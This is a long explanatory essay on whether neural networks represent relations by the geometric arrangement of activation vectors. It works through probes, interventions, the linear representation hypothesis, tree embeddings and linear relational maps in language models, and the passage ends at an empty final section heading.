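# Do neural networks represent relations in a way of their own? The relation-representation hypothesis and how it could be tested

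## What does it mean to say that a network represents something?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through many simple calculations. Training adjusts these calculations automatically until the outputs come out right, so the people who build a network can inspect every number in it without knowing what any of them stands for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers mean. Much of it relies on the idea that a network marks each property of its input by a direction in a space of numbers.

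The idea is easiest to apply to properties of a single thing, such as a review being favourable or a word being French. Relations are harder, because "Tuesday comes before Friday" and "a spaniel is a kind of dog" are facts about two things. According to the relation-representation hypothesis, networks represent some relations through the relative positions of their internal records of the related things, with no separate direction for each fact. To judge the hypothesis, we need some idea of what those records are and what counts as evidence that a network represents anything.

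### Activation vectors and directions

A neuron here is one number that the network computes from other numbers. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer is computed from the one before. The list of values at one layer is called an activation vector. The lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) give the reason for studying the whole vector at once: in a network that runs straight from input to output, each layer is a bottleneck that fully determines everything after it, so its activation vector must contain whatever the later layers need.

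Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate activation vector for every token position at every layer. In a large model, each vector has thousands of entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the process as a running total, in which each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds that update to them. Some updates carry information from one token to another, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

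Suppose a network that reads film reviews has a layer of two neurons, so that each activation vector can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. A warm review of a drama gives (3, 4), a gushing one gives (6, 8), and a lukewarm review of a comedy gives (4, −3). Suppose also that favourable opinion lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product measures how far a vector extends along this direction, and we compute it by multiplying the entries pairwise and adding the results. For the warm review, this gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The gushing review gives 10, and the lukewarm one gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A dot product of zero means that the two arrows are at a right angle, so the lukewarm review's vector has no component along the direction of favourable opinion.

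Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle, regardless of length. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The warm and gushing reviews have a cosine similarity of 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, although one vector is twice as long as the other. A warm review of a comedy, at (7, 1), has a reading of 4.2 + 0.8 = 5 along the favourable direction, the same as the warm drama review, but the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.71. They differ because the comedy review is the sum of five units along the favourable direction and five along a second direction, (0.8, −0.6), which marks comedy.

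Neither neuron in this example means anything by itself, since the first one rises with both warmth and comedy. Neurons in real networks are often like this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one explanation, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Spaces with many dimensions have room for an enormous number of such directions.

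Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two neurons. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Fitting in more features than neurons causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

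"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions, from any function of the input to any property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, without committing to one. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, attributes part of the difficulty to researchers using the word for both the dog's head in a picture and the thing inside the network that responds to it. Philosophers of mind call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. It helps to use "feature" only for the content, a property of the input that a network is said to represent. A direction is then one candidate for the vehicle, among others.

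### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually test whether a layer carries a given feature by training a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from activation vectors. They run labelled inputs through the network without altering it, save the vectors at one layer, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe learns only a direction and a threshold. A probe with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2.5 would classify all four film reviews correctly.

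A probe's score depends heavily on how the researcher describes the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study of a small model trained on game records of Othello, a two-player board game with black and white stones. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75%. Probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth layer. The network was the same in both cases, but someone who had stopped at the first result might have concluded that it had no linear record of the board.

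A failed linear probe is thus weak evidence of absence. A powerful probe that succeeds may have learnt the task by itself instead of finding an answer that was already there, which is one reason to prefer simple probes. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have often also assumed that a linear probe reveals the features the network uses.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. It supports a formation claim, which is that the information has formed in the activations and a simple reader can extract it. A use claim adds that the network draws on the information to produce its output. Lee and colleagues find that writing on the subject often conflates the two, although formation concerns the computation from the input to the vector and use concerns the computation from the vector to the output. A network that grades film reviews might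 carry a readable trace of each review's length, left over from processing the text, even if length has no effect on its grades. The probe would score just as well whether or not length affected the grades, because it takes only the activations as input.

Testing a use claim requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation vector while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the researcher adds (3, 4), which is five units along the favourable direction, to the lukewarm comedy review at (4, −3), giving (7, 1). The favourable reading rises from 0 to 5 and the comedy reading stays at 5. If the network uses these directions, its verdict should become favourable and it should still treat the film as a comedy. If the verdict doesn't change, the probe has probably found a direction that the network doesn't use.

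Interventions have limits too, because they can show that one vehicle matters without ruling out others. Other researchers have found a single direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show the direction is the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusal.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The view that features are directions has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues gave it its popular form in 2022: networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In their notation, each feature *f* has a direction *W*, and when several features are present with strengths *x*, the activation vector is the sum

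*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

which is how the warm comedy review came to sit at (7, 1). The features themselves can be as complicated as one likes. Recognising a dog's head in a photograph takes many non-linear steps, and the hypothesis says only that the result, once computed, goes into the vector by simple addition.

Their main argument for expecting this is that later layers can easily use a feature that lies along a direction. Each neuron first takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is a dot product, so it can pick out such a feature in a single step. Recovering a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers. The argument makes linear storage likely where a later layer has to recover the feature in few steps, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of storage.

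Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on the right formulation. Some mean that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and others mean that features add and scale as vectors do. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng instead separate the claim that a network stores features linearly from the claim that a linear reader can recover them.

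The most important distinction here is between the weak and strong forms of the claim that features are directions, which Lewis Smith (2024) drew in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are.

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since many examples of linear features are little evidence about the features nobody has looked for. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that a better title would have replaced "could be wrong" with "is wrong", but this referred to the strong form combined with the assumption that every direction has one human-readable meaning. Smith was only sceptical of the strong form alone. Barez and colleagues reach a similar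 position from the evidence up to 2026. Probes and interventions have succeeded with a wide range of features, but there are also well-documented exceptions, so they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

The question matters in practice because researchers' justification for some of their main tools, including linear probes and steering vectors, depends on the answer. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen way. The intervention on the film review was a small example. To compute a steering vector, they commonly take the average activation vector over one set of prompts and subtract the average over a contrasting set.

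The third tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long learnt list. Its encoder turns the vector *h* into a set of coefficients *z*, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by the matching direction and adds the results. Training brings this sum close to *h* while keeping the number of non-zero coefficients small. Given (7, 1), a good autoencoder would return 5 for "favourable", 5 for "comedy" and 0 for every other entry. It needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to probe for. Researchers used one to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model wrote more about the bridge.

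If some features are not directions, these tools can still give useful results, but the results may misdescribe the network. In Smith's example, a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with too long a list may instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The nine would account for the activation vectors very well but would hide that the model represents colour and shape separately.

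### Claims that could turn out wrong

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "The 8.15 never leaves early" is falsifiable because one early departure would refute it, whereas "the 8.15 leaves when the time is right" is compatible with any departure. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability a requirement for scientific hypotheses. A falsifiable claim can still be true and pass every test. Claims that can't be falsified are usually too vague, and Smith remarked in discussing the essay that "disproving a vague hypothesis is quite difficult". The linear hypothesis is open to this objection, which Lee and colleagues would address by tying each claim to a named model, layer, feature and dataset. A rival account of relations must also be falsifiable.

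The motivation for such a rival is that directions seem better suited to representing properties of single things than relations between them. "Favourable" is true or false of one review, so a single reading along one direction can record it. "The cup is above the book" involves two things, and it becomes false if they change places. The same goes for one event coming before another, or one category being a kind of another. A network may well have an activation vector for the cup and another for the book, each with its own readings for colour, size and use, but it is unclear where among those numbers it could record that the cup is above the book.

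## What does the relation-representation hypothesis claim, and when is it a distinct claim?

Saying that a network represents a relation, such as the cup being above the book, can mean at least three different things. The relation-representation hypothesis concerns only one of them.

### Three meanings of "representing a relation"

A network might represent a relation with a vector of its own, such as a single direction for "above" or a single vector that leads from any country to its capital. There is some evidence of a capital-city vector. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of language models answering questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers the models added a specific vector to the activations, and without that step they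 answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". Adding the same vector on other prompts could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the vector is at best part of how these models find capitals.

A relation can also be a map, meaning a rule that turns one item's vector into another's. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on a finding by Hernandez and colleagues that, for a given relation, one linear operator roughly reproduces the step from the subject's vector to the object. A linear operator is a table of weights, *W*, that turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums. With a constant vector *b* added, the map from a subject *s* to an object *o* is

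*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

and researchers call it a linear relational embedding. If *W* leaves every vector as it was, the map only adds *b*, so the capital-city vector is a special case. Maps suit relations like "has as its capital", which give one answer for each country. They suit "is larger than" less well, because a country can be larger than a hundred others.

Under the relation-representation hypothesis, the relation lies instead in the arrangement of the items' vectors. Two items stand in the relation when their vectors are arranged in some geometric way, such as being close together. No standard text states the hypothesis under this name. The closest recent statement is in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, by Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026). They ask how a language model might link descriptions of water to temperatures, such as "boiling water" to 100 °C. The model could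 have a shared direction for each link, or it could arrange the two sets of vectors in parallel, so that the pattern among the descriptions matches the pattern among the temperatures. They argue for the parallel arrangement, and point out that a direction for each link would fill the space with a vast number of directions.

These possibilities can overlap. Suppose a network puts France at (1, 2) and Poland at (4, 6), which are 5 units apart, and reaches each capital by adding (0, 3). Paris is then at (1, 5) and Warsaw at (4, 9), also 5 units apart. Adding the same vector to every country gives the capitals the same arrangement as the countries, so a researcher who finds two matching arrangements can't conclude that the relation between country and capital has no vector of its own. A map with a different *W* can distort the arrangement. If it doubles the first number and leaves the second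 alone, the two capitals are about 7.2 units apart.

### Second-order isomorphism and structural correspondence

The idea is older than language models. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a mental representation need not resemble the thing it represents. As Cowley and colleagues summarise the argument, the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Shepard and Chipman called this a "second-order isomorphism" because the relations among representations resemble the relations among the things represented, even if no representation resembles its own object.

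Shepard found such a match in his experiments on mental rotation, although he had no theory of what mental images were made of. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) describes how people judged whether two pictures showed the same solid object from different angles. The time they took rose linearly with the angle between the two views, so the duration of the mental process corresponded to an angle in the world. The same approach is attractive for neural networks because we can measure the distances between activation vectors without knowing what any single direction stands for.

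Philosophers of mind have a closely related notion, structural correspondence, in which internal states can be paired with external things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Artiga (2026) connects it to Frank Ramsey's 1931 remark that beliefs are maps by which we steer. A street map is useful because the spatial relations between its points match those between the places. Philosophers have applied the notion widely. Swoyer's examples in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* include the reduction of natural numbers to sets and several kinds of mental representation.

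The relations on the two sides can be of different types. The standard example is the place cell, a neuron in a rat's hippocampus most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Place cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, so activating together corresponds to being close together in space. Williams notes that in several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through these links while the rat stays still and uses them to find the shortest route to a goal.

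Route planning matters to the example because most philosophers don't think a correspondence is enough for representation. Correspondences are too easy to find, and Williams reports broad agreement that the system must also use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. Artiga also includes use in a working definition of structural representation, but doubts that the concept can serve philosophers' theoretical purposes under any interpretation.

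### A formal version

We can state the hypothesis more exactly by combining these ideas. Take a set of items and a relation *R* between them, such as "is closely related to" among animals. Let *h* be the rule that gives each item its activation vector at a chosen layer. Before looking at the vectors, choose a relation *S* that can hold between two vectors, such as "is less than 2 units from". The network represents *R* by arrangement if two conditions hold:

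1. For any two items *x* and *y*, *R*(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *S*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) is true.
2. The network's output depends on whether *S* holds between the vectors.

Condition 1 is a formation claim and condition 2 is a use claim. Real networks are noisy, so in practice "exactly when" has to mean "with few exceptions". Many relations come in degrees. For these, it is more natural to ask whether a distance between vectors rises and falls with a distance between items.

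We have to choose *S* in advance. Otherwise, any set of vectors could meet condition 1, because we could list the pairs whose items stand in *R* and call that list *S*. Isaac makes the more general point that we can't say whether two structures match until we specify which relations count. For example, we can pair the whole numbers with the fractions one for one, so the two sets match in size. They don't match in order, because there is always another fraction between two fractions, but there is no whole number between 2 and 3. Similarly, the lines between stations on the London Underground map correspond to real connections, but the distances on the map are misleading. For the hypothesis, *S* has to be a relation of distance or angle, and we have to say whether we measure it on whole vectors or only along certain directions.

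The rule *h* must also allow for the fact that, in a transformer, the same item can have a different vector in every sentence. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, originally defined structural representation by a one-to-one matching, which would rule this out. After an objection from the philosopher Corey Maley, Mallory agreed that there was no good reason to forbid two vectors from representing the same thing. Condition 1 should then hold for any of an item's vectors within the contexts the claim covers.

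Condition 2 excludes matches that have no effect on anything. Williams borrows an example from earlier work in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the pattern of colours happens to mirror something in the person's surroundings. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron, so the colours don't represent anything. Changing a single activation vector is not enough to establish condition 2. If the output changes, we know the network responds to that vector, but it might respond the same way whatever the other vectors were. Williams notes this gap in a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who traced the effects of changing particular activations but did not test whether the model was sensitive to relations between them.

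Even when both conditions hold, it can be hard to say what *R* is. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that three language models gave to colour words with the positions of the colours in a standard model of human colour perception. The match was modest but statistically significant. However, people also use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the vectors may reflect how people write about turquoise and navy, and the match with the colours themselves may be a side effect. Condition 1 can't separate these readings if the pattern of word use and the pattern of colours fit the vectors equally well. Williams would decide between them by asking which correspondence explains the model's success at its task.

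### Order along a direction

The simplest relation to test the hypothesis on is a total order, in which every two items have a definite ranking, like dates in a calendar. A network can represent one with a single direction. The film reviews from earlier already do this for "more favourable than", since comparing their readings along the favourable direction ranks any two of them. If *u* is the favourable direction, then

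*S*(*v*, *w*) is true when *u* · *v* > *u* · *w*

which is the same as saying that *u* · (*v* − *w*) is greater than zero. For the gushing and warm reviews, the difference is (3, 4), whose reading along (0.6, 0.8) is 5. Only the difference between the vectors matters, so we could move both by the same amount and the ranking would survive. In this sense the order is a fact about their arrangement.

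It is also a fact about features. Each review has a degree of favourableness, which is a property of that review alone, and the network represents it along a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Williams cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found dimensions in language models' activations along which historical events lay in chronological order. We could say that the arrangement of the events mirrors their order in time, or that the models have a feature for date. Both descriptions are true of the same vectors, and neither requires an extra direction for the fact that one event came before another.

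This does not show whether the network ever compares two dates. A model that only uses the date of one event at a time could have the same direction. The network uses the order of two events only if some part of it takes in both dates and responds to the difference between them.

### A tree built from right angles

Hierarchies look like a better case for the relational account, because a tree of categories doesn't fit on a line. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, describe a simple way to build one out of vectors. We give each edge of the tree its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. We put the root at zero and represent every other node as its parent's vector plus the vector for the edge between them. Suppose "animal" is the root, with "mammal" and "bird" below it, "dog" and "cat" below "mammal", and "robin" below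 "bird". This tree has five edges, so we need five vectors, *e*₁ to *e*₅:

| Node | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | 0 |
| mammal | *e*₁ |
| bird | *e*₂ |
| dog | *e*₁ + *e*₃ |
| cat | *e*₁ + *e*₄ |
| robin | *e*₂ + *e*₅ |

To find the distance from dog to cat, we subtract one vector from the other. The shared *e*₁ cancels and leaves *e*₃ − *e*₄. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of its length is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the number of steps from dog up to mammal and down to cat. For dog and robin, nothing cancels, so the difference is *e*₁ + *e*₃ − *e*₂ − *e*₅. Its squared length is 4, which is the number of steps between them through animal. The same holds for any two nodes of any tree, because each step of the path is at a right angle to all the others.

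The distances have to be squared because ordinary distances cannot match all the path lengths in the example. Suppose they did. Mammal is one step from animal and one step from dog, and animal and dog are two steps apart, so mammal would have to lie exactly halfway along the straight line between them. Mammal would also have to lie halfway between animal and cat. Dog and cat would then be at the same point, although they are two steps apart. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) contains an independent version of the construction for evolutionary trees, whose branches have different lengths. There too, the straight-line distance is the square root of the distance along the branches.

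Coenen and colleagues wanted to explain a finding about BERT, a language model from Google. Hewitt and Manning had shown that, after a single linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors was roughly proportional to the number of steps between the words in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The construction shows why the square would appear and how a network could build such a tree without much coordination. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a random step for each edge gives approximately the right distances, and placing a new node requires only its parent's vector.

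Distance alone doesn't tell us which of two categories is the more general, since dog is as far from mammal as mammal is from dog. The dot product does. In this tree, *v* is a kind of *w* exactly when

*v* · *w* = *w* · *w*

if we ignore the trivial case of a category and itself. For dog and mammal, both sides are 1. For robin and mammal, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, and for mammal and dog in the wrong order, they are 1 and 2. We therefore have a relation between vectors that matches "is a kind of" perfectly and that we can state before seeing any data. If a network used it, both conditions of the formal version would be met.

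Yet every vector in the table is a sum of features, as in the linear representation hypothesis. We can read *e*₁ as the feature "mammal", and the other four as "bird" and the features specific to dogs, cats and robins. The vector for dog is then the sum of "mammal" and the dog feature. The squared distance between two animals is the number of features that only one of them has, and the test for "is a kind of" checks whether the first has all the features of the second. A good sparse autoencoder run on these vectors would return the five features, and its output would look ordinary.

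Finding a hierarchy or an order in a network's activations therefore doesn't by itself favour the relational account over the view that features are directions. It is evidence against a cruder linear account, in which each fact about a pair of items has its own direction. The small tree has 15 pairs of nodes, and five directions fix all 15 distances. A tree with 1,000 nodes would need 999 directions for 499,500 pairs. Fewer directions are enough because, when the items are represented well, their representations already determine the relations between them.

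### Relations that the items' properties do not settle

Order and hierarchy are easy to represent in this way because the items' own properties determine the relation. If we know how hot the soup and the tea are, we know which is hotter. Similarly, we can tell which of two events is earlier once we know their dates, and that a dog is a kind of mammal once we know what makes something a dog and what makes something a mammal.

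"The duck is on the capybara" is different because complete descriptions of the duck and the capybara, each taken alone, would leave open whether the duck was on top, underneath or somewhere else. A network with one fixed vector for ducks and another for capybaras can't record the answer in those vectors, because the vectors would be the same if the animals changed places.

A transformer can do better, since its vectors depend on the sentence. It might add a feature for "on top" to the duck's vector and one for "underneath" to the capybara's. This works for one pair but not for two. If the duck is on the capybara and the frog is on the turtle, all four vectors would be the same if the duck and the frog swapped places. The network also needs a way to tie the duck to the capybara, which researchers call binding. It might move the duck's vector towards the capybara's, so that closeness recorded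 which animals belonged together. Other proposals, such as tensor products, combine each item's vector with a vector for its role. Moving the duck's vector can also be described as adding a feature to it, something like "with a capybara". Still, relations like "on top of" are a harder test for any account than "hotter than", because they can't be worked out from features that the items have independently of each other.

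"Arrangement" can also be understood more or less broadly. In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Heemskerk and Piccinini argue that a sentence-like thought such as "Alice loves Bob" is itself a structural representation, because the way its parts fit together corresponds to the way Alice, love and Bob fit together. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that sentences work differently from maps. If the closeness of contour lines on a map shows how steep a hill is, it can't also show something unrelated, whereas a sentence can join almost any subject to any predicate. Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that this is a difference of degree.

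If they are right, a network that stored its facts as something like written sentences would count as using structural representations, and the relational account would cover almost any network that represented relations. Restricting *S* to distances and angles avoids this, but Shea's point about contour lines then applies. If the distance between two animals' vectors represents how closely related they are, the same distance can't also represent whether they are sitting together. A network could still represent both by using separate subspaces, which are groups of directions within the same space. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT does something similar, with information about grammar in one subspace of each word's vector and information about meaning in another.

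### Several formats or one redescribed

Mallory thinks that transformers represent some things by directions in activation space and others by the distances between activation vectors, and that it is a mistake to look for a single way in which networks represent things. Natural languages have both words that refer to objects and sentences that can be true, and the brain seems to use several kinds of representation, so there is no obvious reason for an artificial network to use only one.

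The distances matter because transformers use attention heads to move information from one token to another. An attention head transforms the vectors at each pair of positions and takes a dot product of the results, which determines how much information passes between them. So the network acts on a relation between two vectors. Mallory contrasts this with the recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and compresses everything into a single running vector. A recurrent network has no operation that compares one word's vector with another's.

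Mallory uses this contrast to distinguish three formats. In a nominal format, the relations between vehicles carry no information about the things they stand for, as in some ways of splitting text into tokens. In an analogue format, the relations between vehicles mirror relations in the world. Structural representation requires an analogue format and operations that act on those relations. An analogue format satisfies condition 1 of the formal version, and a structural representation satisfies both conditions. The same arrangement of word vectors could therefore be a structural representation in a transformer but only analogue in a recurrent network.

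Maley rejects the distinction between analogue and structural representation. Mallory defends it, arguing that we can always add ways for a medium to vary without adding operations that respond to the variation. The distinction is worth keeping for the relation-representation hypothesis, whatever we call its two sides, because it separates formation claims from use claims.

One can argue, however, that arrangement only redescribes features. The distances between vectors follow from the vectors, so anyone who knows each item's features and each feature's direction can work out the whole arrangement, as with the tree of animals. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) raise a similar possibility for the grammatical trees in BERT, which may exist because the difference between two words' vectors encodes the grammatical link between them. Some of Coenen and colleagues' measurements fit this suggestion.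 In an ideal tree, all pairs of words one step apart would be the same distance apart, but the average squared distance ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of link. The argument also applies to attention. The dot product of dog and cat in the table is 1 because they share one feature, "mammal", so an operation that compares the two vectors also counts their shared features.

I find this argument convincing for the order and the tree, but it shows less than it seems to.

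Conversely, if we know every distance between the vectors, including their distances from zero, we can reconstruct the vectors, except for the orientation of the whole pattern. Ignoring orientation is useful when we compare networks, since two networks that learnt separately have no directions in common. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, compared arrangements across many small networks. The arrangements were consistently similar among networks that classified colours, and also matched human judgements of colour, but they could differ among networks that recognised faces.

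The redescription also needs the right features to exist. Suppose a network places "icy water", "warm water" and "boiling water" at 0, 1 and 3 units along one direction, and 1 °C, 35 °C and 100 °C at the same distances along another direction at a right angle to it. "Boiling water" and 100 °C then have no feature in common, and the dot product of their vectors is zero. The two orderings correspond only in their spacing. This is the parallel arrangement that Cowley and colleagues have in mind, and an account based on shared features can't explain it.

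An account that relies on linear maps still can. A rotation that turns the first direction into the second would take each description of water to its temperature, and such a simple map would work because the patterns match. The six vectors have the same positions whether the network applies such a map, compares the patterns in some other way or never connects them. Which of these it does depends on its computations.

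## Can directions and linear maps account for relations?

The idea that a direction can represent a relation comes from work on word vectors, in which a model gives each word a single list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that pairs of words related in the same way could have similar differences between their vectors. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same step through the space led from the male word to the female word in both pairs.

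Researchers tested such offsets with analogies of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?" They computed *b* − *a* + *c* and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. According to Lee and colleagues, the GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests but fell below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016. Accuracy on one set of relations therefore did not reliably predict accuracy on another.

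A full linear relational embedding, *Ws* + *b*, can select parts of a vector as well as add an offset. For example, it could keep the part of a musician's vector that concerns instruments and discard the part that concerns birthplace.

### Extracting a linear map from a network

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside transformers. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers add information about Miles Davis to the vector at the last token of his name. Let *s* be this vector at a middle layer, and let *o* be the last-layer vector that the model converts into the next word, "trumpet". The layers in between compute *o* from *s* in many non-linear steps. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether *Ws* + *b* would give the same answers.

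To find *W*, we change *s* slightly and see how *o* responds. Suppose that each vector has only two entries, and that the entries of *o* are the scores for "trumpet" and "guitar". Miles Davis has *s* = (2, 1), and the network computes *o* = (5, 1), so it answers "trumpet". Raising the first entry of *s* by 0.1 changes *o* by (0.2, 0.1). Raising the second entry by 0.1 changes *o* by (0, 0.3). Dividing these changes by 0.1 gives the weights in *W*:

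*Ws* = (2*s*₁, *s*₁ + 3*s*₂)

For Miles Davis, *Ws* is (4, 5). *Ws* + *b* must equal (5, 1), so the constant *b* is (1, −4). For Cat Stevens, *s* is (1, 3) and *Ws* is (2, 10). Adding *b* gives (3, 6), so the map predicts "guitar".

This is a first-order approximation, like a tangent to a curve. It is exact at Miles Davis and may go wrong further away. If the network actually computes (2, 7) for Cat Stevens, the map gives the right word but underestimates how far *o* moves between the two musicians. Hernandez and colleagues found the same shortfall in real models and corrected for it by multiplying *W* by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, their main test model. They also averaged *W* and *b* over eight subjects for each relation. Since they calculated the map from the network's own responses and trained nothing, no probe could have learnt the task by itself.

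### Which relations have a linear map?

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts. Most of the relations were factual, such as a country's capital, and the rest concerned common sense, language and social bias. They scored the maps only on examples that the model answered correctly, so gaps in the model's knowledge could not explain a low score.

The researchers used two scores, faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same word. Causality measures whether the map can guide an intervention, and so tests a use claim. To change the model's answer for Miles Davis to "guitar", we need to move *o* from (5, 1) to Cat Stevens's (2, 7), a change of (−3, 6). Running *W* backwards, we find that changing *s* by (−1.5, 2.5) should do this. The edited vector is (0.5, 3.5), close to Cat Stevens's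 own (1, 3). The researchers put the edited vector into the running network and counted a success if the answer became "guitar".

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. These are some of the scores for GPT-J:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% |
| country to largest city | 92% | 99% |
| country to capital | 88% | 99% |
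| musician to instrument | 59% | 76% |
| star to constellation | 41% | 27% |
| company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| person to mother | 14% | 39% |
| person to father | 7% | 28% |
| company to CEO | 6% | 31% |

The CEO result is the hardest for a linear account to explain. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Changing the layer did not help. The researchers concluded that the model finds these answers by a more complicated, non-linear process. The linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggested there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

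Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. Even the CEO map, which hardly ever predicted the right name, produced a successful edit 31% of the time. A map can evidently capture something the model uses without capturing enough to replace the model's computation.

The researchers also tried a plain offset, *s* + *b*, which did worse than the full map. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that for morphological relations, which link different forms of a word, *W* alone did nearly as well as *W* and *b* together. If that is right, these relations are linear but are not the fixed offsets that the word-vector work led people to expect.

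### Relations as properties of the subject

Later work suggests that the maps mostly extract properties that the subject's vector already contains, rather than each being the network's own record of a relation, stored once and applied to every subject. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* tested this by applying each map to the subjects of every other relation, and found that the maps extract broad properties that several relations share. For example, the map from a capital city to its country and the map from a food to its country both extract something like "country of X".

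Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, went further and tried to predict a map's faithfulness without using the relation. They gave the model a neutral prompt, "X is known for", and built a linear readout of what it was likely to say about each type of subject, such as a person or a country. They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps, where 1 would mean both put the relations in the same order.

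Linear maps therefore seem to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. To check prominence separately, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject. It mentioned a city's country 96% of the time but a person's father only 11% of the time. Prominence isn't the whole explanation, since the maps did better than expected on the gender of first names, which has only two possible answers, and worse than expected on people's parents, where there are hundreds.

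Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how a network could work this way. They trained a one-layer transformer to memorise random facts, with several relations for each subject. The vector it learnt for a subject was approximately the sum of the vectors for that subject's answers, one for each relation. A small later component selected the answer for the relation in the question. When the researchers froze this component and gave the subjects suitable vectors for a new set of facts, it selected the new answers, which shows that it had learnt how to select answers rather than memorising the facts.

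The linear account works best for relations that can be treated as properties of their subject. A network can represent "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" as a fact about Miles Davis alone. "Plays the trumpet" is then one of his features, with a direction like any other, and the relation needs no further representation. The same approach would work for capitals, currencies and native languages, and researchers have also used linear maps to get from a concept to its parent category. This approach does not extend easily to "is larger than", which has too many correct answers, or to "on top of", because the subject's own properties do not determine what it is on top of.

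### The effect of training data

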